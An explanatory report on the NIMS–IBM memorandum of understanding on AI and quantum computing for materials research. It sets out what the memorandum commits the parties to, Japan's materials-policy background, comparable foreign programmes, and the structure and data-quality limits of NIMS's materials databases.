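# The NIMS–IBM memorandum on an AI platform for materials research

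## What did NIMS and IBM agree to?

On 1 July 2026 the National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS), Japan's public research institute for materials, and the computer company IBM announced a memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence and quantum computing in materials research. NIMS would contribute the materials data it has collected, along with its laboratories. IBM would contribute its AI and quantum computing technology. In their joint release, NIMS (2026) and IBM Japan give the aim as a common base for the use of AI in materials science, and they list three areas of work:

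- Applying advanced AI and mathematical algorithms to materials. The AI includes foundation models, which developers train on a large body of unlabelled data and then adapt to many tasks; large language models (LLMs), which are foundation models for text, able to read and write it; and agents, which are language models that plan, call tools, read the results and decide on the next step.
- Exploring whether quantum computing can help materials research. A quantum computer works on qubits, units of information that can hold a weighted mixture of 0 and 1 where an ordinary bit holds one or the other.
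- Building a research base for materials science by joining up data and improving infrastructure.

These areas are at very different stages. NIMS researchers already use language models. ACN Newswire reported that a team led by Yukari Katsura has developed two tools to speed up the building of Starrydata, a database of material properties drawn from scientific papers. NIMS and IBM propose only to look into the possibility of using quantum computing.

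### The two parties

NIMS was formed in 2001, when two state institutes merged, one for metals (founded in 1956) and one for inorganic materials (1966). It is based in Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo. NIMS's June 2026 brochure, *Fostering paradigm shifts through materials research*, lists 1,637 staff, including 377 permanent researchers, and revenue of ¥36.9 billion for fiscal 2025. Contract research brought in ¥11.5 billion of that, so NIMS routinely works with outside partners. Its best-known products include a red phosphor that gives white LEDs a natural tone. The important part of NIMS for the memorandum is the Materials Data Platform (MDPF), the centre that builds and runs its databases on polymers, metals and other subjects.

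The other party is IBM Research Tokyo, the Japanese laboratory of IBM's basic-research division. In December 2025, IBM announced IBM Material DX, a commercial service for materials development built around IBM Research's discovery tools. IBM had also signed a memorandum on quantum technology in May 2024 with another Japanese national institute, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST, 2024).

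The July release includes a photograph of eight people, five from IBM Japan and three from NIMS. The caption lists their names and posts but does not identify the signatories. The NIMS representatives are Kazuhiro Hono, the president; Masayuki Takeuchi, an executive vice president; and Masahiko Demura, who heads the division that includes the MDPF. The IBM representatives are Takeshi Fukuda, the director of IBM Research Tokyo; Seiji Takeda, a principal researcher there who works on AI models for materials; Michiharu Kudo, a manager at the laboratory; and two people from IBM Japan's business development and strategic alliances group.

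### The wording of the release

According to the Japanese headline, NIMS and IBM agreed to collaborate "toward building a next-generation materials research platform" with generative AI. The headline alone could give the impression that a platform is already being built.

According to the opening sentence, NIMS and IBM have concluded a memorandum toward a collaboration, and it is the collaboration that aims at a platform. The next sentence gives the purpose of the memorandum itself. The two sides intend to discuss future technical studies and joint research and development from a long-term perspective, and that sentence doesn't oblige either of them to build anything.

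The rest of the text is just as tentative. The heading over the three areas describes them as "to be examined", although the line below it describes the two sides as moving ahead with a partnership in them. They will then draw up plans for specific projects based on their discussions, so there were no specific projects to announce on 1 July. IBM and NIMS will "examine the possibility" of advancing innovation by combining their strengths. They will also consider how to widen cooperation with unnamed leading Japanese research groups in AI and quantum algorithms. The final paragraph describes them as pursuing "opportunities".

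The headline and text differ partly because of the Japanese word *kiban*, which can mean a software platform but also a foundation, a base or infrastructure. NIMS and IBM use it for the databases NIMS already runs, the research platform they hope to have, "basic technology" in general, and (in *kiban moderu*) foundation models. To "build a *kiban*" could therefore mean launching an online service that suggests candidate materials in response to chemists' questions, or it could mean agreeing on file formats. The release fits either reading, but the English word "platform" makes the more ambitious one sound settled.

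The term "generative AI" appears only in the headline. Quantum computing, one of the three areas, is not in the headline, and the subtitle has only "advanced computing".

NIMS and IBM left a good deal out:

- how much money either side will spend
- how long the memorandum lasts
- how many people will work on it
- which projects come first
- which data IBM may use, and on what licence
- who will own the results, including any model trained on NIMS data

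Some of these gaps are unusual for a memorandum. AIST publishes a list of its own memoranda, and most entries include a field of work and an end date. For instance, AIST lists its memorandum with South Korea's standards institute as running from January 2024 to January 2029. With an end date, outsiders know when to ask what the agreement produced.

The data licence is probably the most important omission. NIMS's system contains data that NIMS produced or compiled, but it also takes in data from users at universities and companies, which NIMS shares only with their consent. NIMS may therefore need those users' permission before it can let IBM train a model on everything in the system.

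Two other recent agreements, one signed by NIMS and one by IBM, use firmer language than the memorandum. Four weeks before the memorandum, NIMS signed a comprehensive agreement with Kyoto University whose stated aim is "implementing concrete collaboration" in research and training (NIMS, 2026). In November 2025, IBM and the Japanese materials maker JSR agreed to launch a joint research programme on AI for the chemical industry, in which they would build a platform and extend a foundation model for materials development (JSR, 2025). NIMS and IBM have a similar project in mind but, unlike JSR and IBM, have not yet agreed to start it.

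### What a memorandum binds its parties to

Parties to a memorandum of understanding usually agree to very little, though the name alone does not settle how much. The Texas transport department tells its staff, in TxDOT's *Memorandum of Understanding*, that the term "has no established legal meaning", and requires them to use a separate contract template for anything they want to be binding. The U.S. Treasury defines a memorandum of understanding as an agreement that is not legally binding but sets out each party's responsibilities. But lawyers at the University of Toronto say people often wrongly assume that such a document is binding, or wrongly assume that it is not. They say it often serves as a placeholder until the parties have negotiated a definitive agreement, and that if it is non-binding, either side can walk away without legal consequences.

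Japanese practice is similar, though the law firm Nishimura & Asahi notes that parties sometimes make the most important terms binding, because changing them after a public announcement is awkward. Negotiators also use non-binding terms as reference points when they write the final contract. A party can be liable even under a clearly non-binding memorandum if it negotiates insincerely once talks have reached an advanced stage. The firm gives the example of Sumitomo Trust Bank, which sued the banking group UFJ after a planned merger collapsed in 2004. Sumitomo accused UFJ of breaching its agreement to negotiate, and received ¥2.5 billion (about $21 million) when the two settled on appeal in 2006.

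That case is hard to apply here, because NIMS and IBM are at the start of their talks and no one has described a deal from which either could withdraw at the last minute. They may well have agreed to binding confidentiality terms, which are common in such documents, but the release neither confirms this nor rules it out. Based on what they have made public, they have committed to keep talking and to draft project plans.

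NIMS routinely signs memoranda. Between May and July 2024 it signed them with three American national laboratories (Ames, Argonne and Oak Ridge) and with the French research organisation CNRS. NIMS's *News Academic collaboration* lists several more from 2025 and 2026, with universities in Germany, Taiwan, India and Vietnam. The memorandum alone is therefore weak evidence that a large programme will follow.

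A collaborative research agreement would be much stronger evidence. NIMS's *Collaborative Research* describes the standard process for making one. A company first works out the research title, goals, scope and timeline with NIMS researchers, and the institute's Industrial Collaboration Office then drafts a contract. Under the usual terms, the company may use shared patents free of charge but not exclusively, NIMS may license those patents to others, and the two split the patent costs equally. NIMS also offers customised arrangements, and IBM would probably need one because the usual terms all concern patents, whereas a partnership of this kind would mostly produce trained models, software and cleaned-up data.

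The same page lists NIMS's joint centres and industry platforms since 2006, with partners such as Rolls-Royce, Toyota and SoftBank. NIMS marks ten of the 27 entries as ended, several after four or five years. The latest entry is from December 2024, and IBM is not among the listed partners.

No follow-up to the memorandum, such as a project, contract or budget, has come to light for July to December 2026. The English list in NIMS's *Press releases 2026* (2026), which runs to 14 September, has no IBM item, and neither does the English news on NIMS's home page up to 25 November. This is weak evidence, because the English press list also lacks the July announcement, so a follow-up that NIMS issued only in Japanese would not appear there either. Five months is also a short time for two large organisations to turn a discussion into a contract.

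### Materials, and why new ones take so long

Materials researchers describe a material by its composition, structure, processing and properties. Composition is which elements the material contains and in what proportions. Structure is how its atoms are arranged, from the repeating pattern of a crystal up to the grains visible under a microscope. Processing is everything done to make the material, such as melting, pressing, heating and cooling. Properties are the characteristics that matter to the user, such as strength, conductivity or colour.

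A material's composition and processing together produce its structure, which largely determines its properties. Composition alone is a poor guide to those properties, since graphite and diamond are both pure carbon. Carbon steel quenched in water from red heat is hard and brittle, while the same steel cooled slowly is softer and easier to bend. Older jet engine alloys began to fail at about 720 °C. NIMS developed alloys that withstand much higher temperatures and makes them as single crystals, with no boundaries between grains. A database that recorded only the ingredients of these alloys would leave out much of why they work.

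There are too many possible materials to test them all. About 80 elements have a stable form, and there are 1,581,580 ways to pick four of them. If a researcher varies the proportions in steps of 10 per cent, keeping all four elements present, each choice gives 84 mixtures, or roughly 133 million in total. A laboratory that tested 100 a day would need more than 3,600 years, even if it processed each mixture in only one way. Most of the mixtures would be useless, and experienced chemists can rule out whole groups of them at a glance, but interesting discoveries often turn up where nobody expected them.

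Computation can narrow the search for materials before anyone makes a sample. Electrons hold a material's atoms together and govern most of its properties, and quantum mechanics gives an equation for them. Solving that equation exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest systems, because its unknown, the wavefunction, depends on three coordinates for every electron. A water molecule has ten electrons, so storing its wavefunction with only ten grid points per coordinate would take 10^30 numbers.

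Density-functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method, gets round this. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the electron density, meaning how much electron there is at each point in space, is in principle enough to determine the lowest energy of the system. The density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are, so on the same grid it takes 1,000 numbers. A year later Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham turned the proof into a practical recipe, in which the energy of the electrons is a sum of four terms:

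E[n] = T[n] + E_ext[n] + E_H[n] + E_xc[n]

Here n is the density. T is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that don't interact but have the same density as the real ones, E_ext is the energy of the electrons' attraction to the atomic nuclei, and E_H is the energy of the ordinary electrical repulsion of the density with itself. E_xc, the "exchange-correlation" energy, is everything left over. A program starts from a guessed density, calculates the forces it produces, and solves for electrons moving under those forces to get a new density. It repeats this until the density stops changing.

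Nobody has an exact, usable formula for E_xc, so researchers use approximations. These work well enough for many solids, but they do badly where electrons strongly influence one another's motion. The common ones also underestimate the band gap, the energy that separates an insulator or semiconductor from a metal. In standard programs, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so twice as many atoms take about eight times as long. A calculation on a few hundred atoms in a perfect crystal also reveals little about grains, cracks or the effect of slow cooling. These limits leave room for two technologies relevant to the memorandum: AI models that learn from past DFT results and experiments and give answers far faster, and quantum computers that might one day handle the strongly interacting electrons that DFT gets wrong.

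Neither would remove the delay after a discovery, when someone has to make the material in quantity, shape it, and show that it lasts and is worth the price. In 1988 one of NIMS's predecessors discovered a bismuth-based superconductor, which loses all electrical resistance below a critical temperature of more than 100 K (−173 °C), very high for its time. It could be used to make very strong magnets and power cables without losses. In the 2026 brochure, 38 years later, NIMS reports that the material is still being tested for practical use.

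## Why does Japan want an AI platform for materials research?

Materials made up 22% of Japan's exports in fiscal 2024, or about ¥24 trillion out of ¥108 trillion. The Cabinet Office (2026) gives these figures in *On the Recommendations for Advancing the Materials Innovation Strategy*, a set of slides from July. The category includes metals, plastics and the like as well as advanced materials, and Japan leads in several of the advanced ones. It holds 48% of the world market for semiconductor materials and more than half the market for both carbon fibre and multilayer ceramic capacitors, the tiny charge-storing parts in nearly every electronic device.

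The government is worried about the research behind those sales. The Cabinet Office's panel on materials strategy, a group of company executives and senior scientists, listed the field's problems in *Toward Stronger Materials Innovation through a Knowledge Value Chain* (March 2025). They included a weaker international presence in journals and at conferences, fewer young researchers and students, and a need to make wider use of existing data platforms.

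In the July slides, officials say it has taken about 20 years to get a new material into use, mostly through trial and error that depends on individual researchers' instinct and experience. The bismuth superconductor is an even slower example, still in testing after 38 years. The officials also concede that Japan's existing data platforms have not led to a steady stream of new materials.

AI is only part of the government's materials policy. The education ministry (2026), which oversees NIMS, summarised the materials measures in a recent economic package in five points. Four concern the supply of critical minerals, magnets, magnetic sensors and recycled materials. The fifth is a single line about promoting "AI for Materials", a programme to combine AI, data and autonomous experiments. In autonomous experiments, software chooses each experiment, machines carry it out, and the result guides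 the next choice.

### Takeda's case for national models

On 8 December 2025, Matlantis, Microsoft and IBM presented their AI for materials to the panel. IBM sent Seiji Takeda, who later appeared in the memorandum release's photograph. In his slides, *Reforming R&D in the Materials and Chemical Industry with AI Foundation Models and Agents*, Takeda (2025) asked whether Japan was heading for a "materials defeat" by 2030.

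Part of his argument was about pressure from abroad. Regulators are restricting whole families of chemicals. Some governments are limiting exports of rare earths and graphite. Countries that buy chip-making chemicals from Japan are learning to make their own. The United States, the European Union and China are spending heavily on digital technology.

He argued that Japanese companies' reliance on skilled people at the bench and on the factory floor, once a strength, has become a weakness. These workers' knowledge is hard to pass on when they retire, and they are often reluctant to use AI. Research spending has stagnated, and the number of Japanese materials papers in the top 10% by citations fell by 23% in ten years.

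Takeda wanted company leaders to drive the change, because trials started by more junior staff tend to get stuck on comparing models' accuracy at one task. He also wanted more openness, although many materials makers had told him it doesn't suit their field. He proposed that companies and laboratories keep their own know-how private, while the state pays for open databases and foundation models as a strategic resource for Japan. He didn't propose a single official model, since different models are good at different things.

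The 2030 date is the weakest part of Takeda's argument. He put it as a question, and his slides don't connect a fall in papers to a loss of markets within five years. Japan's present market shares are high, but they rest partly on discoveries from the 1980s and 1990s and might not yet reflect a recent decline in research. Competitors in China or the United States could also use an open model, and Takeda didn't explain how the proposed openness would still give Japan an advantage.

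IBM also sells the kind of services he was recommending. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the meeting (2025), a participant asked how IBM makes money when part of the technology is shared. IBM replied that the common base is a shared asset and its business is helping customers build specialised models on top. If the state paid for the base, IBM could expect a larger market for the part it charges for. IBM also said that it has about as many academic customers as corporate ones, but that its large infrastructure deals are mostly with national research institutes. NIMS is a national research institute. Eight days after the meeting, IBM announced IBM Material DX, the service Takeda's slides had described.

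Takeda could still be right. Before any company spoke that afternoon, people at the meeting had said that large American projects were moving quickly and that Japan was investing too little by comparison. They were less sure about the economics of sharing. One questioner doubted that companies would contribute to common tools without a visible return, and the reply was that the state would have to design the incentives.

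### The recommendations of June 2026

At the same meeting the panel set up three task forces to turn the government's revised materials strategy of June 2025 into concrete measures. The panel's answer came on 12 June 2026, in *Recommendations for Advancing the Materials Innovation Strategy*. The panel (2026) wants Japan to use AI for Materials to develop materials ten times as fast as before. NIMS and AIST would act as hubs for companies, universities and other institutes, with four main lines of work:

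- large AI models for materials
- a "data factory", to keep building up the calculated and experimental data that the models need
- AI-driven laboratories, which could search for materials and work out production methods day and night
- joint development of new composite materials, in which companies could use secure computation (methods that compute on several parties' data without showing the data to the others)

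The memorandum covers much of the same ground, except that quantum computing is not among the panel's measures.

Eventually, companies would pay an annual fee to use the models, data and laboratories. This departs from Takeda's proposal for an open model, because only paying members would have access. The panel gives no reason for charging, but it may have found a fee easier to defend than asking taxpayers to fund something foreign competitors could download.

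The timetable begins in fiscal 2026 with feasibility studies, in which companies would help to choose themes such as materials for data centres. Construction would follow, and new research infrastructure would start operating from fiscal 2030. By then the panel wants an internationally recognised hub that has raised "a considerable sum" from government and industry. It also wants enough courses to train 30,000 people a year in AI for materials: 17,000 new master's and doctoral graduates and 13,000 people who are retraining. This is all a proposal to ministries and other bodies, so the timetable itself doesn't commit any of them.

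The June text has no budget. The July slides give one figure, about ¥10 billion "to begin with" for materials, beside the name of the education ministry's AI for Science programme. The ministry's evaluation of that programme (2026) gives a total of ¥37 billion up to fiscal 2028 for all the sciences, so the ¥10 billion is probably the materials share. In March, the ministry (2026) expected to support about 15 large projects at roughly ¥2 billion each. At that price, ¥10 billion would pay for about five projects. It would fund only a small part of a national network of automated laboratories, which is presumably why the panel emphasises private money so strongly.

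The tenfold target is hard to test because the panel doesn't define development speed, and none of the targets in its timetable measures it. If the starting point is the 20 years in the July slides, ten times as fast means two years from the first experiments to practical use. That is roughly in line with the mass production within "just a few years" anticipated in the slides.

In the outline of its AI for Science strategy (2026), the education ministry expects large automated laboratories to run experiments more than 100 times as fast, but to raise research productivity only sevenfold and double the number of papers. Although these figures are hopes rather than measurements, they suggest that most of the gain in experimental speed is lost in the rest of the research process.

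In written comments in May, a panel member had asked for firmer targets. The comments appear in the Cabinet Office's minutes of the panel's 16th meeting (2026). The member wrote that companies will invest if they can see what results to expect, so the panel should track how much data researchers gather on unexplored materials and whether the new system has led to even one model case of a new material. The member admitted that this would be difficult at present. The final targets include neither measure.

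### The overlap with the memorandum

Three of the eight people in the memorandum photograph took part in this work. Kazuhiro Hono, the president of NIMS, is one of the panel's 13 members and attended the December meeting where Takeda spoke. Masahiko Demura, whose division at NIMS includes the MDPF, sat on the task force for AI skills and data. Takeda sat on the task force for international strategy and talent.

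The third task force, on research and development, was responsible for planning the AI hub, according to *On the Task Forces and the Japan Growth Strategy* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Its members included Ryo Tamura, a group leader at NIMS, but nobody from IBM, so NIMS was much closer to the central decisions than IBM was. AIST also had a senior executive on the task force, so both institutes that the task force picked as hubs had a say in the choice. In May, one member said that RIKEN, another large national research institute, should also have a role, but the final text doesn't name it as a hub.

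NIMS and IBM announced their memorandum 19 days after the recommendations. In the release, NIMS says it hopes IBM's computing will speed up its efforts towards AI for Materials, the same term the panel uses.

This context doesn't prove that the policy caused the agreement. The release mentions neither the panel nor any government programme. The president of NIMS would be an obvious choice for almost any national panel on materials, and Takeda works on the technology the panel wanted to hear about, so NIMS and IBM could easily have found each other without the panel. Their talks may also have begun before December 2025. NIMS and IBM may even have influenced the policy by arguing for measures that suited plans they already had.

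### Programmes elsewhere

The July slides compare Japan's ¥10 billion with the funding for three foreign programmes: about ¥48 billion for the US Genesis Mission, ¥22 billion for Canada's Acceleration Consortium and ¥16 billion for Britain's Materials Innovation Factory. Japan's figure is the smallest, but the comparison is rough because the American figure covers more than materials.

The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy (DOE) programme to speed up science with AI, and its stated aim is to double American scientific productivity. DOE (2026) named 278 projects on 22 July in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*. They range from nuclear power to chip design and critical mineral extraction, and the largest is a $60 million nuclear project. DOE still has to negotiate the awards and can withdraw any of them.

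MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports $293 million in available funding, close to the Cabinet Office's figure. But DOE had already awarded $320 million in December 2025, partly for automated laboratories, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The Cabinet Office's figure is therefore probably too low for the whole programme, but too high for its spending on materials.

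Three weeks after the NIMS announcement, the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA (2026) reported that IBM had also promised the American programme, the Genesis Mission, access to its quantum computers worth up to $50 million over five years. NIMS and IBM have announced no comparable figure for their own partnership.

Canada's programme is closer to what the Japanese panel has in mind. The Acceleration Consortium at the University of Toronto develops "self-driving labs" that combine AI and robotics to find new materials and molecules. It received C$200 million in April 2023, the largest federal research grant ever awarded to a Canadian university, according to the University of Toronto (2023).

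The consortium estimates that a new material now takes about 20 years and $100 million to reach the market. It hopes to cut this to as little as one year and $1 million, Global News reported. That would be twice the speed-up the Japanese panel wants. The consortium also had a three-year head start, and in July 2026 it was still expanding its research, with two new joint grants announced by IVADO (2026), a partner in Montreal. Takeda's slides list the consortium among the groups that have reused or extended IBM's open models.

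The newest rival is a commercial one, the AI Materials Foundry, a network of more than 45 companies and research institutions. CuspAI, a company founded in Cambridge, England, in 2024, launched it on 20 July 2026. NVIDIA supplies the computing and Meta supplies a model of how atoms behave, according to North American Clean Energy's *CuspAI Launches 'AI Materials Foundry'*. Members use CuspAI's platform to design a material, simulate it, plan how to make it and coordinate the experiments.

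The Foundry has no published budget, but CuspAI has raised over $650 million, according to Mitsui Chemicals (2026), which has joined as a founding member. That is roughly ten times Japan's opening ¥10 billion. In its main example so far, a project with the Finnish chemicals company Kemira, CuspAI screened 300 trillion possible molecular structures and arrived at 20 candidates within six months, as AEI (2026) reported. The candidates still need further testing, so the project is evidence of a fast search but not yet of a finished product.

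The Foundry could compete with the Japanese hub for members. Tokyo Electron, the memory maker KIOXIA, SoftBank and the chemicals company Resonac have joined alongside Mitsui Chemicals, according to imec's *CuspAI launches 'AI Materials Foundry' a global network to accelerate breakthrough discoveries*. The panel hopes companies like these will pay annual fees to the Japanese hub. Resonac's chief technology officer had served with Takeda on the task force for international strategy. Companies can belong to both, but the Foundry is already running, while the Japanese hub is still at the feasibility-study stage.

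## What data does NIMS hold, and can a model learn from it?

The memorandum release names four of the data resources NIMS would bring: PoLyInfo for polymers, AtomWork-Adv for inorganic crystals, Kinzoku for metals, and Research Data Express (RDE), which takes in data from new experiments. The MDPF develops and provides all four, and NIMS ranks them among the world's leading large-scale data platforms.

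The sizes below come from NIMS's *Polymer Database (PoLyInfo)* and *Metallic Materials Database (Kinzoku)*, and from the running count on NIMS's AtomWork-Adv website. The size for RDE comes from *Building the data infrastructure for next-generation materials science* (2026), in Science and Technology of Advanced Materials: Methods.

| Resource | Origin of the data | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PoLyInfo | published papers | 112,771 polymer samples, 357,812 data points (public data, September 2026) |
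| AtomWork-Adv | published papers | 409,723 crystal structures, 746,888 X-ray diffraction entries, 568,195 property entries, 49,650 phase diagrams |
| Kinzoku | NIMS's own long-running tests | 1,071 materials, 158,380 property values |
| RDE | users' instruments and notes | over 16,000 datasets, over 3 million files (January 2026) |

The rows count different things, so the totals are little help in judging which resource is worth most. An X-ray measurement may take minutes, while some of the tests in Kinzoku ran for years.

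Most of the public detail on these systems comes from NIMS staff, writing in a journal that NIMS co-publishes. They are often frank about the weaknesses of their data, but their papers aren't independent assessments.

### PoLyInfo

Polymers are long-chain molecules made of repeating units, and they include all plastics and rubbers. PoLyInfo began in 1995 as a project of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. NIMS took it over in 2003 and pays for it from its own funds.

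*NIMS polymer database PoLyInfo (I)* (Ishii, Ito and colleagues, 2024) describes how editors build the database. They read scientific papers and copy out each sample's properties and measurement conditions from the text, tables and graphs. Polymer specialists then identify the repeating unit, check whether the database already has it, and give it a standard name. A different person does each step, and reviewers can send an entry back. The editors accept only experimental results, not calculated ones.

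Each record describes one sample from one paper. For example, the editors gave a sample of the plastic poly(but-1-ene) the number 0072103-001-001-001. The four parts of the number identify the paper, the polymer, the way its chains were made, and the larger structure the chains formed afterwards, for instance through moulding or heating. The record can also include the starting chemicals, chain length, additives, processing, and any of about 100 properties.

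In January 2024, Ishii and colleagues reported 161,464 samples and 494,820 property values, about 40% more than the website now lists. NIMS doesn't explain the difference, but it also sells a dataset that includes unpublished data, so the older figures may include records that the public site doesn't show.

Even the larger figure leaves many polymers out. In 2024 PoLyInfo had 18,697 homopolymers, which are polymers with only one kind of repeating unit. Ishii and colleagues estimate that chemists could realistically make about 100,000. Among polymers with large repeating units, they found that the number of known examples halves with roughly every eight extra carbon atoms, and they extended that curve back to the smallest units. The method is rough, but it suggests that more than four-fifths of the practical homopolymers are missing.

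### AtomWork-Adv

AtomWork-Adv covers inorganic materials, such as metals, ceramics and minerals. According to NIMS's *Inorganic Material Database*, a brochure for users, a crystal record contains:

- the substance's name, composition and type of structure
- the raw materials and the method of synthesis
- the state of the sample, and the method and temperature of the measurement
- the dimensions of the crystal's repeating cell and the positions of the atoms in it
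- the paper that reported it

Other records contain properties, diffraction patterns (how a crystal scatters X-rays, used to identify it), and phase diagrams, which map the form a material takes at each composition and temperature. The data come from about 1,000 journals, according to the Japanese version of the brochure.

AtomWork, an older free database, covers papers only up to 2002. Its website, NIMS's *Inorganic Material Database*, credits the PAULING FILE, an international project with section editors in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Japan and Britain. NIMS launched the paid AtomWork-Adv with about 274,000 crystal structures from papers up to 2014 (NIMS 2018). It now has about 50% more, and NIMS is still adding data, including 14,923 structures and 25,597 property entries in March 2026.

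NIMS plans to close the AtomWork-Adv website on 15 September 2027. It will instead sell the data through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. NIMS describes the new format as one for the AI era. The change suits the memorandum because an AI agent can use an API far more easily than a website built for people.

### Kinzoku

The data in Kinzoku (Japanese for "metal") come mainly from two long series of tests. NIMS's predecessor in metals research began the first in 1966 to measure creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under a steady load, which eventually breaks parts in boilers and turbines. The other measures fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated loads, and its first data sheet appeared in 1978. Asia Research News' *Measuring the wear and tear of metals* reports that some fatigue samples go through as many as 10 billion cycles over several years.

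This makes Kinzoku the hardest of the four to copy. A rival with enough money could hire editors to read papers, but it would still need decades to repeat NIMS's tests.

*A unified model for metallic materials reliability data and its application* (Matsuda, Demura and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIMS organises the results. (Masahiko Demura is the division head from the memorandum photograph.) The model has four levels. A material has a composition and a grade. A piece is a part of that material, with its own heat treatment. A test has a method and a machine, and a property is what the test measured.

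One example is a steel tube with 0.97% chromium and 0.12% carbon. Its makers heated it at 910 °C for 10 minutes, cooled it in air, then heated it at 670 °C for 70 minutes and cooled it in air again. NIMS pulled pieces of the tube under several conditions, including stresses of 373 and 333 megapascals at 500 °C and 265 and 216 megapascals at 550 °C, and recorded how long each piece took to rupture.

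The level for pieces matters most for welded joints. The metal that melted, the metal that got hot without melting and the metal further away all behave differently, so a single strength value for the whole joint would be wrong for at least two of them.

Some entries in the original sheets are words or ranges, which a program can't calculate with. NIMS's software converts "RT" (room temperature) to 25 °C, a "trace" of an element to zero, and a range to its midpoint, and keeps the original text in another column. These choices are mostly harmless, but changing a trace to zero can matter, because very small amounts of some elements, such as boron, can noticeably change how a steel creeps.

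### From a raw file to a record in RDE

PoLyInfo and AtomWork-Adv depend on what scientists chose to publish. RDE, which NIMS launched in January 2023, collects data directly from laboratories. It has more than 5,000 users. Its main task is handling instrument makers' incompatible file formats and laboratories' different names for the same quantity.

Fujima, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Research Data Express*, set out the method, and NIMS's *What Is Invoice Mode* goes through the simplest case, with one experiment and one raw file:

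1. The researcher chooses a "dataset template" for the type of experiment, or writes a new one. The template defines what to record and includes a program to process it.
2. The researcher uploads the instrument's file, here `20250101_myexp.dat`, and fills in a web form with conditions that the file may lack. The template generates this form and checks the entries, as NIMS explains in its guide to template files.
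3. The template's program reads the raw file and combines it with the typed-in notes. It translates terms into those common in the field and extracts metadata, meaning data that describe the data, such as the date or the instrument settings. It can also calculate the quantities that a machine-learning model will need.
4. RDE stores an unchanged copy of the raw file, a table of the results as `20250101_myexp.csv`, two plots and a log of the processing. Other researchers with access can then find the dataset and reuse it.

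The templates are RDE's most important design choice. According to NIMS's *RDE system and data structuring features paper published on STAM Methods* (2026), they standardise how researchers define a format but leave the format itself open. A battery laboratory and a steel laboratory can therefore both use RDE without first agreeing on one set of columns. NIMS and its users have made more than 1,900 templates.

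The drawback is that training one model on many laboratories' data may require somebody to match up columns, because two groups may have registered the same kind of measurement through different templates. Shared templates and common terms reduce this work but don't remove it. The three million files also don't represent three million experiments, since even the simple example above produces several files from one measurement.

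### What pinax adds

NIMS built pinax, an online workspace for machine learning on materials data, partly to record how researchers get from a table of data to a prediction, which the data alone don't show. The service opened on 23 December 2025 and is free to researchers at Japanese universities and companies, according to NIMS's launch announcement (2025). They can use NIMS's data inside pinax but can't download them.

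pinax records each analysis as a network. The nodes are datasets, models and results, and the links show which of them produced which. Each node can include who did the work, when, and with what data and algorithm. Researchers can also attach their hypotheses and their reasons for choosing one approach over another, according to NIMS's *pinax*, the service's guide.

In one example from the guide, researchers wanted to improve the magnetic properties of thin iron–platinum films. They brought microscope images and magnetic measurements from RDE into pinax, used a program to suggest which conditions to try next, and ran new experiments under those conditions. NIMS wants to extend this into a loop that runs by itself with automated equipment.

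Asia Research News' *A new system to track material design processes* describes pinax as capturing the reasoning behind a design. Pinax does capture the researchers' reasoning if they write it down. For a neural network, it can show which data and steps went into the network, but not why the network gave one alloy a higher score than another.

### What a model learns when conditions are missing

The glass transition temperature is the point at which a polymer changes from hard and glassy to soft and rubbery. PoLyInfo has more than 63,000 values for it, more than an eighth of all its property values in 2024. Ishii and colleagues checked these by looking for samples with more than one value, and found many. For one sample of polyethene, the plastic in carrier bags, the database gives −90.2 °C on first cooling and 48.5 °C on first heating. Both values come from the same paper and the same way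 of reading the measurement curve.

Suppose someone trains a model on these two values and gives it only the polymer's chemical structure. The structure is the same in both cases, so the model has to give a single prediction, p. Many models learn by making the total squared error as small as possible, which here is

(p + 90.2)² + (p − 48.5)²

The total is smallest when p is the average of the two measurements, −20.85 °C, which is about 69 degrees from each.

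More data of the same sort wouldn't help. If nine values out of ten came from heating, the best prediction would move to 34.6 °C, even though the plastic hadn't changed. The model would have learned which measurement chemists prefer. If the data also recorded whether each sample was being heated or cooled, the model could learn both values.

Ishii and colleagues picked this extreme case from the region of the plot where values disagree. Other conditions also matter. Some methods shake or bend the sample while its temperature changes, and the result depends on how fast they do it. Sunlight also changes polymers. PoLyInfo has four samples of one polyethene that spent different lengths of time in the sun and have different densities and strengths. Ishii and colleagues warn that the repeating unit alone isn't enough to predict a property, although many data scientists use it that way.

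Editors can't record a condition that a paper left out. How regularly the side groups are arranged along a polymer chain affects the polymer's melting point, glass transition and solubility. PoLyInfo records this regularity for 12% of the 27,746 entries in a table sorted by how chemists made the chains. The share is 45% for a method that gives good control over the arrangement and only 4% for the most common method, which gives little control. Anyone using this feature in a model must either discard most of the data or guess the missing values.

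RDE could do better, because researchers fill in the form while the experiment is fresh in memory, and a template can make some fields compulsory. But a complete form can still contain the wrong quantity. In a talk in May, Michihisa Koyama (2026), a professor at Shinshu University who used to lead a unit at NIMS, advised laboratories to record the measured composition of the finished material rather than the amounts weighed out, and the temperature inside the reactor rather than the controller setting. Even a measured composition may not show whether an element is present as a metal or an oxide, or whether it is spread evenly.

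### Measured and computed data

Researchers could avoid some of these gaps by computing properties instead of measuring them. *ARIM-mdx Data System* (2024), a paper on another Japanese data platform, describes the two main methods, DFT and molecular dynamics, the second of which follows the motion of atoms step by step. A program can apply the same settings to every material, including materials that nobody has made, so databases of computed crystals such as Alexandria can grow very large.

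A computed value usually describes an idealised sample, and a DFT value also includes the method's known errors. Molecular dynamics tends to overestimate a plastic's glass transition temperature because a simulation can usually cover only a tiny fraction of a second, which means the simulated plastic cools far faster than any plastic in a laboratory.

Computed data can also lack recorded conditions. Koyama showed his own group's inventory as an example of poor record-keeping. One line listed 1,304,686 DFT results without the version of the software that produced them. For other calculations, his group had used versions 5 and 7 of a neural network that approximates DFT. Two versions can give different energies for the same arrangement of atoms, and a model trained on a mixture may fit the difference as if it were a chemical effect.

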